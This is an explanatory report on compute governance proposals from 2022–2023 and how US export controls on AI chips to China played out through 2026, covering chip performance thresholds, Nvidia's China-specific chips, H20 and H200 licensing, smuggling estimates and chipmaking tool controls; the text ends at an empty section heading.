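# Compute governance proposals of 2022–2023 and the record of US chip export controls

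## What was proposed in 2022 and 2023, and how to judge it

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both the calculations that go into training and running AI models and the chips that perform them. Compute governance starts with hardware, at an earlier stage than most AI regulation, which addresses a company, a product or a use. It deals with who may buy the most powerful chips, where those chips are located, who rents time on them and how much calculation goes into one model.

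The idea became a major policy on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and over the following year researchers, think tanks and one large technology company proposed going much further. They wanted registries of chip owners, licences for large training runs, identity checks on people who rent chips, and even switches for turning off whole data centres. Governments adopted only some of these proposals. By December 2026, enough had happened to check the proposals against events.

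### Why chips looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance, though it appeared a little after most of the proposals. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, did not all agree with every claim. The paper starts from the inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms, compute and the skilled people who use them. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, and governments have had little success in containing such information. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one developer can use at a time.

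This matters only if compute makes much difference to what AI can do. As evidence that it does, Sastry and colleagues cite the growth in compute behind notable AI systems, which had doubled roughly every six months since 2010 and increased about 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together, which they would hardly have kept doing if the extra compute had not kept producing better models.

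On this account, four properties make compute practical to regulate. Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, needs 2,500 eight-chip servers at about 10 kilowatts each, so it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide, although finding it does not reveal what runs inside. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse it to others or cut off a customer who rents it.

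Compute is quantifiable too, using two units with similar names. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, and a count of FLOP measures a total, such as all the calculation that went into training a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster is. The two units are related in the same way as miles and miles per hour. A machine that runs at one petaflop/s performs 10^15 operations each second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds. It would need more than a million days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that the US government set for large training runs in October 2023. Ten thousand such machines at full speed would need about 116 days.

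Finally, the supply chain is so concentrated that a government with influence over a few firms has influence over nearly every advanced AI chip. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits on silicon. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China.

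These properties are not equally reliable. Large clusters will still need power, and people will still be able to count chips, whatever any government does. Market concentration can change, however, and a country that loses access to the market has a strong reason to change it. Excludability is also weaker than it sounds, because an owner's ability to keep others from using a chip doesn't mean a government can keep that chip from crossing a border.

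Most product law punishes harmful use and leaves development alone, so advocates of compute governance also have to explain why AI should be treated differently. Sastry and colleagues answer that a finished model is a file. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and running a copy takes far less compute than training the original. If regulators wait until people are using a dangerous model, copies may already be out of their reach. Training is the stage when outsiders have a chance to notice, because the developer has to gather thousands of chips together.

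The same paper lists ways the approach could fail. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective each year. Some dangerous models are small and specialised and never need a big cluster. Developers might also learn to spread a training run over many sites. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, estimated roughly what that could involve. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 on laptops would take around 10,000 MacBook Pros, worth $24 million, for a month, while a training run on proper chips cost less than $1 million. The author did not think this threatened the general case, but added that Chinese labs might pursue such methods anyway because export controls had left them without the best chips.

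### What an export control does

Several of the proposals build on export controls. A controlled chip is one powerful enough that US rules require a licence to send it to China and certain other countries. The seller applies to BIS for this export licence, which permits the sale, and BIS decides according to a review policy it has announced in advance.

That policy matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, a licence requirement is close to a ban. Under a presumption of approval, it is mostly a way for the government to learn who is buying what. Case-by-case review falls between the two. In January 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and chips of equal or lower performance from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exporters who could certify certain facts about the chips and their users.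 These exporters still needed a licence, but had a better chance of getting one.

The Entity List restricts exports by recipient rather than by product, naming foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies abroad produce with American components, tools and software, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2024). This matters for AI chips because American companies design most of them but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. TSMC uses American tools, so the rule can apply to its chips even if they have never been in the United States.

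All of these instruments apply to goods that change hands, but a Chinese company that rents time on a controlled chip in someone else's data centre imports nothing. Such remote access was still unrestricted in October 2023, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023).

### The proposals

Luke Muehlhauser drew up the broadest list, in April 2023. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on Anthropic's board, but he wrote for himself. Lizka (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, reposted the text in full. Five of his twelve ideas concern hardware or could use compute as the measure of which models to regulate:

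- control the export of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), perhaps defined as those trained with as much compute as $1 billion could buy;
- require security features on cutting-edge chips, which could verify compliance with the rules, limit what a chip may do or shut it down remotely;
- track such chips from owner to owner, and require a licence to gather large numbers of them;
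- track the development of frontier models and require a licence for it;
- create means for shutting down large clusters and training runs quickly, for example a power switch with no network connection.

Three of the other seven proposals would have required information security, safety testing by independent auditors, and incident reports. The rest would have clarified who is liable for harm, allowed AI companies to cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and funded research on alignment and evaluation and on defensive security. Muehlhauser meant the proposals to work together. He thought that without chip tracking, developers could escape the other compute rules by using undeclared chips, and that without licences for frontier models, security requirements would be hard to apply.

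A month later Microsoft, which would itself be subject to such rules, endorsed some of them. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) set out the company's blueprint for AI regulation, which included know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Banks already work under KYC rules, which require them to verify who a customer is and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft's version, called KY3C, would oblige firms to know their cloud, their customers and their content (Technology Record, 2023). In its voluntary commitments of July, Microsoft (2023) also promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. The endorsement was useful evidence that KYC was workable, but Microsoft was also one of the three big sellers of computing power. Critics of licensing were already arguing that it would raise barriers to competition and let established firms shape the rules in their own favour.

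Researchers also applied the banking analogy to the gap in the export controls. Fist, Heim and Schneider wrote in 2023 about Chinese firms that evaded the controls. Egan and Heim then proposed a scheme in which cloud companies would check any customer whose use approached a compute threshold. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, pointing out that a cloud company can see how much compute a customer is using and stop the service at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip. A ban might also push Chinese developers to other suppliers.

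That same month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed that BIS record where exported chips were supposed to be and inspect a random sample. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and to report very large computing clusters. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations.

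| Author | Date | Measure | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, reposted by Lizka | April 2023 | Twelve ideas, among them chip tracking, chip security features, licences for large clusters and frontier models, and rapid shutdown | Lower existential risk from AI; more government knowledge of dangerous clusters and models; slower spread of the riskiest models |
| Smith, for Microsoft | May 2023 | Know-your-customer duties; in July, support for licensing highly capable models | More accountability in AI development |
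| Author of the essay in Asterisk | 2023 | Chip registry; developers register large training runs in advance | Regulators know who can train a frontier model, and can hold the training run to safety standards |
| Egan and Heim, after Fist, Heim and Schneider | 2023 | Identity checks on large cloud customers | A narrower gap in the export controls; early warning of sudden advances |
| Fist and Grunewald, for CNAS | October 2023 | Registry of exported chips, random inspections, more money for BIS | Smuggling falls from a possible thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year to tens or hundreds |
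| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large clusters | The government learns of frontier models before the public does |

### Two groups with different aims

The proposals in the table had different aims. The officials behind the October 2022 controls wanted to hold back China. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) quotes BIS's stated purpose for the rule, which was to restrict China's "ability to obtain advanced computing chips". Egan and Heim describe the motive as fear that AI would strengthen hostile armed forces and assist human rights abuses, and CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* treated the policy as a transformation of the whole technological contest between the United States and China. Fist and Grunewald also focused mostly on China. They mentioned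 terrorists and rogue states, but defined success as keeping the number of chips smuggled into China below what one AI lab would need.

Muehlhauser was worried about human extinction, so a dangerous model was as much of a problem if an American company trained it as if a Chinese one did. His licences and shutdown switches would have applied mainly to American companies. His omissions also suggest that staying ahead of China was not his main aim. In a footnote, which Lizka reproduces, he explains that he left out hardware export controls because they had "both pros and cons". He allowed that they might be a necessary complement to some of his own ideas, and that controls on chipmaking equipment helped preserve a single supply chain to which safety measures could later be added. He also left out subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, which he weakly expected to do more harm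 than good because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner.

The Asterisk essay takes a view close to Muehlhauser's. It describes export controls as "one rather blunt tool" for keeping chips in places that enforce safety rules, and its author hoped that light regulation of only the largest projects would make the controls unnecessary. Egan and Heim proposed identity checks both to repair the export controls and to lay the groundwork for domestic safety rules.

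This overlap made alliances easy, but it hides different standards of success. Both camps proposed a chip registry. Fist and Grunewald needed it to cover exported chips, so that BIS would notice when some went missing. The Asterisk author needed it to cover everyone's chips, including those of American labs, so that a regulator would know who could train a frontier model. A registry of exports alone could fully satisfy CNAS and still give a safety regulator almost no information about the companies most likely to build such a model.

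The aims can also conflict. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, the United States loses the chokepoint that any later safety rule would depend on. Sastry and colleagues reported this worry after Huawei began selling phones with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023. They also reported the counterargument that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022.

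### The reaction to Muehlhauser's list

The best-known critic of the list was the economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*. He could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones also need regulatory consent and that this has not held them back much. He objected to security features on chips, which struck him as "a proposal for a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and predicted that they would drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making the suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list, and asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations but did not target government subsidies for AI.

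Muehlhauser's footnote about subsidies, which Cowen's reprint left out, only partly answers the last point, because Muehlhauser declined to recommend new subsidies but did not propose ending existing ones. On surveillance, Cowen read the idea more broadly than Muehlhauser wrote it. Muehlhauser had in mind cutting-edge chips, and the computer Cowen joked about importing from Mexico would not have contained one. Still, a sentence in a blog post does not guarantee that the rules would stay limited to those chips, particularly as consumer chips grow more powerful. Sastry and colleagues evidently took this danger seriously, since they made excluding small-scale and non-AI computing a condition of governing compute well.

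A version of Cowen's worry later arose in a place he had not mentioned. Suspicion alone caused trouble for Nvidia in July 2025, when the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that the regulator cited claims, originally from American experts, that such chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely.

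Cowen's complaint about modelling is more persuasive. Muehlhauser warned that he had explained little of his reasoning and that the post should not convince anyone. He named the effects he expected (better visibility, less proliferation) but not how large they would be or when they would happen, so later events could contradict little in the list.

Ten days after the repost, a reader opened a market for each of the twelve ideas on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Each market asked whether the United States would adopt the idea by 2028, so the prices estimate only the chance of adoption. In April 2026 the price in Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* implied a 44 percent chance. Other ideas stood higher, with information security requirements at 88 percent, incident reporting at 83, testing at 82 and export controls on models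 at 77. Liability rules stood at 39 percent, and the antitrust exemption at 41 in Manifold's *Will the US implement AI incident reporting requirements by 2028?*. Funding for defensive security research had been at 43 percent that February. The ideas that deal most directly with hardware were also rated unlikely. In January 2025, Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown* showed 26 percent, and chip tracking with licences for big clusters was at 40.

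These prices deserve little weight. Twenty-two people had traded on the licence question and eight on rapid shutdown. The information security question, priced at 88 percent, had drawn bets from four people two months earlier, according to Manifold's *Will the US implement information security requirements for frontier AI models*. The site's prices are also hard to reconcile. Traders gave export controls on some generative AI software a 22 percent chance before 2027 and export controls on frontier models a 77 percent chance by 2028, which makes sense only if they expected a dramatic change of policy within about a year.

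### Three questions to ask of each proposal

Adoption by a government is only one part of judging a proposal. It also matters whether the proposal then had the effect its author predicted, and whether the reasoning behind it was right. A single verdict of success or failure does not separate these questions.

Proposals can be adopted to different degrees, through a company's promise, an executive order that the next president can revoke, or an act of Congress. The effects of Fist and Grunewald's proposals are easier to judge than those of Muehlhauser's, because Fist and Grunewald named quantities of chips and Muehlhauser mostly did not. The reasoning behind a proposal usually consists of several claims that can fail separately. The newsletter Programmable Mutter counted five distinct bets in American efforts to control AI worldwide, two on technology and three on politics. Even the bet on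 scaling assumes both that more computing power makes AI more capable and that nobody can build cutting-edge AI without the most advanced chips, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

The October 2022 rule shows why adoption, effect and reasoning need to be judged separately. BIS adopted a rule that identified controlled chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other, which matters because large models train on many chips at once. Nvidia weakened the rule's effect by designing new chips that stayed below the limit and selling them to China legally. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones, and in October 2023 it replaced the interconnect test with measures of performance. The verdict on the rule's reasoning is mixed.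 The narrow assumption that a slower interconnect would make a chip much less useful for training was wrong. But the broader assumption that Chinese developers badly wanted American chips looked stronger afterwards, since CNAS reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion worth of the chips that remained legal.

An author can also be right about a danger whether or not anyone adopts the remedy. Fist and Grunewald warned in 2023 that smuggling could reach tens of thousands of chips a year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024. The same two people produced both figures, so the second supports the first less than an independent estimate would.

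## Limits on the chips China may buy

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. CSIS said the data-transfer condition was meant to confine the rule to chips that companies link together in data centres to train and run large models. China could still buy the fast parallel processors in game consoles.

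The rule covered every buyer in China, even American companies with data centres there, because a narrower ban had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. According to CSIS, one of these centres, the National University of Defense Technology, got the chips through shell companies and kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers with them. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give its armed forces the best commercial technology. The Biden administration said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation, and it concluded that it could not do so while allowing sales of the same chips to civilian firms.

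BIS set the performance threshold as a fixed number, so the gap between the chips China could buy and the best available should have grown each year without any new rule. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, only just exceeded the threshold, at 312 trillion operations per second. The H100 of 2022 was more than three times as fast as the A100. The B200, which Nvidia shipped in large quantities in 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. A buyer restricted to chips at the limit would therefore have been level with the best in 2020, but by 2025 the best chips would have been about eight times as fast. The limit applied to each chip rather than to a buyer's total, so a buyer with enough money could make up part of the difference by buying more chips. That works only if the chips can exchange data quickly, which is why the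 interconnect condition mattered so much.

### Nvidia's first chips for China

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing power but a link between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). A chip needed a licence only if it met the conditions for both processing power and link speed, so the slower link alone made both products legal to export without one. Chips with a slower link can lose time waiting for data from each other, but engineers can schedule much of the exchange to happen while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-known model on H800s.

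Gregory Allen told the House science committee that, according to former officials, the gap in the rules was clear inside the government by December 2022. BIS did not close it until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China over roughly that year, a figure that includes other products as well as the A800 and H800.

ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Together these chips have the computing power of about 155,000 H100s, or 155,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). In the two years before the rule, China had bought about 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100e. So in the first year of controls China legally bought about two and a half times as much AI computing power as in the previous two years. The A100 figure is the least certain, and demand jumped worldwide after ChatGPT, but the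 rule probably did not hold back Chinese purchases much in its first year.

### The October 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and relied on two measures of performance. The first is total processing performance (TPP). AI chips can work on numbers of different lengths, such as 8 or 16 bits, and they are usually faster with shorter ones. To find a chip's TPP, one takes its top speed at each length, multiplies the speed by the length, and keeps the highest result:

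TPP = highest value of (trillions of operations per second × bit length)

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992 either way (312 × 16 = 624 × 8). The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The rule uses these ordinary speeds, not the doubled speeds that Nvidia's brochures often print, which apply only when half the entries in a calculation are zero. The old limit of 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second equals a TPP of 4,800, and BIS kept that figure.

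If the only limit had been a TPP of 4,800, buyers could have got round it by buying more of a weaker chip. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 without controlling gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips, many of which exceed 1,600. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor silicon in square millimetres, excluding any separate memory stacks. Newer manufacturing fits more calculation into each square millimetre, so density is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is.

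BIS wanted to use density to control small modern chips without also controlling older chips that had a higher TPP. The A100's processor covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. A chip one third of that size made with the same technology would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.0. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a higher TPP of 2,000 spread over 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.5.

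Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip needs an ordinary licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower band of chips needs only an expedited licence, which the seller must apply for at least 25 days before shipping to China. A chip falls into that band if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres never need an ordinary licence, whatever their speed.

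| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence under October 2022 test? | Licence under October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The revision also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. For instance, CSET expected BIS to refuse H100 sales to Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia and to consider sales to Tencent's subsidiary in Germany case by case.

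### The H20

A month later Nvidia announced the H20, which it had designed closely around the rule. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is about 1 percent below the lower edge of the expedited band, and its density of 2.9 is a little below the alternative limit of 3.2, so it needed neither kind of licence. This design reversed Nvidia's approach with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but lost some of its interconnect speed. The H20 kept a fast interconnect and had about 85 percent less processing power than the H100.

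The H20 also had very fast memory, which TPP does not measure. Training a model is mostly limited by how fast a chip calculates. Running a finished model, known as inference, is often limited by how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, because it must reread them for each new piece of text. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users. The 2023 rule concentrated on training, which was reasonable given what BIS feared at the time, but it left inference largely unrestricted.

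Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Their combined processing power equals that of about 224,000 H100s, nearly half of all the AI compute China has bought legally from foreign firms, and this figure understates how useful they were for inference. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in revenue from the H20 in 2024, and says Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more when DeepSeek's models became popular.

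In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Smugglers met some of the demand. Three months later the government changed its mind and began to issue licences, and in August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if the two companies gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two legal difficulties with that arrangement. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August the government had still not published any regulation to put the 15 percent payment into effect.

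By then it made little difference, since Nvidia had sold no H20s to China that quarter. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, thought sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). They came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

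Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Chinese authorities had questioned the H20's security in July, and in September the antitrust regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger review. Regulators also banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-performance chip, the RTX 6000D, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP interpreted the bans as a way to promote Chinese chips. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might also be using the security complaints to bargain for better chips or technical disclosures. The H200 episode helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations, because Washington then did offer a better chip.

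### The H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and almost ten times the lower limit of 1,600. Nvidia had not reduced its performance to meet the export limits. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, even though the technical limits were meant to prevent the sale of such powerful chips to China.

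The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect by moving the H200 to case-by-case review. It also capped shipments to China at half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a limit that CNAS estimated would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them there. Taking the government's share as an import tax looks like a way to avoid the constitutional objection to the H20 deal.

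By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each that summer, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026).

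AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Two weeks later Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

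The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Revenue of $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 per chip, while a much less powerful Nvidia card sold to Chinese buyers for about $11,400. Sales earlier in the year were too small to explain the difference. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the figure were wrong. The revenue is more consistent with about 100,000 chips at $24,000 each.

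### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS paper on smuggling, forecast that H200s would supply about 60 percent of the compute China added in 2026. Nobody has published a full count for the year, but the forecast can be roughly checked because each H200 counts as one H100e.

If all ten approved companies received 10,000 chips each, which is a generous assumption, those 100,000 chips would make up 60 percent of the new compute only if all other sources supplied no more than 67,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that smuggling alone supplied 312,000 H100e in 2025, with a low estimate of 176,000. It also credits Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, with about 700,000 H100e since the beginning of 2024, or perhaps 350,000 a year. If smuggling and Huawei's output stayed at those levels in 2026, H200s supplied about 13 percent of the total. Including other Chinese chipmakers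 would lower that share. Counting the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which no mainland data centre could use, would raise it from 13 percent to only about 51 percent.

Grunewald's forecast was badly wrong, but it would have been about right if Chinese companies had bought everything Washington let them buy. If China had imported all 900,000 chips that CNAS thought the cap allowed, H200s would have supplied about 58 percent. The error seems to have been giving too little weight to the possibility that Beijing would stop companies from buying that many, which was easier to foresee after the H20. IFP made a similar mistake in December 2025, when it observed that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200 and expected Chinese companies to buy large quantities.

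### Whether to sell

Supporters of chip sales argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology and that the revenue pays for American research. Huang made this argument for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

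The claim about revenue is the easier to check, and it looks weak. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, including $89.0 billion from data centres. Operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion, and operating income was $64 billion. The company forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any data-centre compute sales to China. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, a large sum, but a company with Nvidia's profits isn't short of funds for research. Not all of the $50 billion would have been extra income either, because customers elsewhere were already buying everything Nvidia could make. IFP noted that H200s compete with newer chips for the same memory and packaging capacity.

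China's dependence on US chips is harder to judge. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China before the controls. Much of that strength came from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which developers would have to replace if they switched to another company's chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

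By October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. That month, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards. Nvidia makes this card for workstations, which the 2023 rule only lightly restricts, but the order is far larger than the three companies would need for workstations. Nvidia warned partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for. According to Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), Nvidia attributed the rush to "outdated" curbs.

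Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, but Beijing decides how much. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, and wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. This gives China American chips where its own are weakest and keeps the rest of the market for its own industry. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. If that is right, selling chips to China cannot keep it dependent for long. The bargaining explanation of the H20 dispute is also less convincing, because China was offered a far better chip and still refused most of the shipments.

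The case for denying China these chips rests on how much computing power they would add. IFP calculated that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and said that Huawei did not plan to match it before the end of 2027. More importantly, IFP estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. Chinese factories would sell every chip they could make either way, so imports would add to China's total without displacing Chinese chips. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China that year if there were no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unlimited.

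That last range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, and it depends on guesses about Chinese demand and about whether American companies adopt a faster 4-bit number format that H200s don't support. The point about supply seems sound to the extent that Chinese factories were at full capacity, and the tripling of H200 prices suggests that computing power of every kind was scarce in China.

Within weeks of the first restrictions, critics warned that they would help Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to find customers while Nvidia was available and would have the whole market to themselves under a ban. Huang says Nvidia's share of that market has since fallen from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have supplied domestic chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, roughly twice what the country has bought legally from abroad. China's own policies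 also contributed to this shift. It adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, and in 2025 and 2026 it turned away American chips that it could have had. CSIS accepted the critics' reasoning in 2022 but thought it incomplete, because the same package of controls restricted the tools that Chinese factories would need to supply those new customers.

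## Limits on chipmaking tools and China's own chips

Chinese chip designers could serve Nvidia's former customers only if factories in China made enough good chips. Some analysts had argued since 2020 that the machines in those factories were a better target for export controls than finished chips.

### The four steps and the controls on each

Making an AI chip takes four main steps. Engineers design the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory, or fab, prints the circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts it into rectangular logic dies, which do the calculating. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic dies much faster than ordinary memory can. In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a base layer with very fine wiring.

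Printing the circuit pattern requires the most advanced machinery. Lithography machines project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch away or deposit material, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), and each new generation roughly doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can reach 7 nm and a little beyond if the fab uses extra rounds of exposure or etching to build up a fine pattern. Each extra round takes time and adds a chance of error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength, so they need fewer rounds.

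EUV was the first of these technologies that China lost access to. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China in 2019, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the American research institute IAPS. The October 2022 rule covered many more types of machine. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that the rule also covered components, design software and Americans who support advanced chip production in China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own tool controls in 2023, and BIS restricted HBM in December 2024.

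| Step | What China finds hard to replace | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American EDA software | October 2022 rule |
| Printing the logic die | EUV machines; the best DUV, etching and deposition machines | Dutch refusal of EUV sales, 2019; US rule, October 2022; Dutch and Japanese rules, 2023 |
| Memory | HBM in large quantities | US rule, December 2024 |
| Packaging | Relatively little | Few |

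A separate restriction from 2020 applies between the first two steps. It uses the foreign direct product rule to stop fabs anywhere in the world from making chips for Huawei with American equipment, so Huawei may not hire TSMC to make the chips it designs.

### CSET's advice on tools and finished chips

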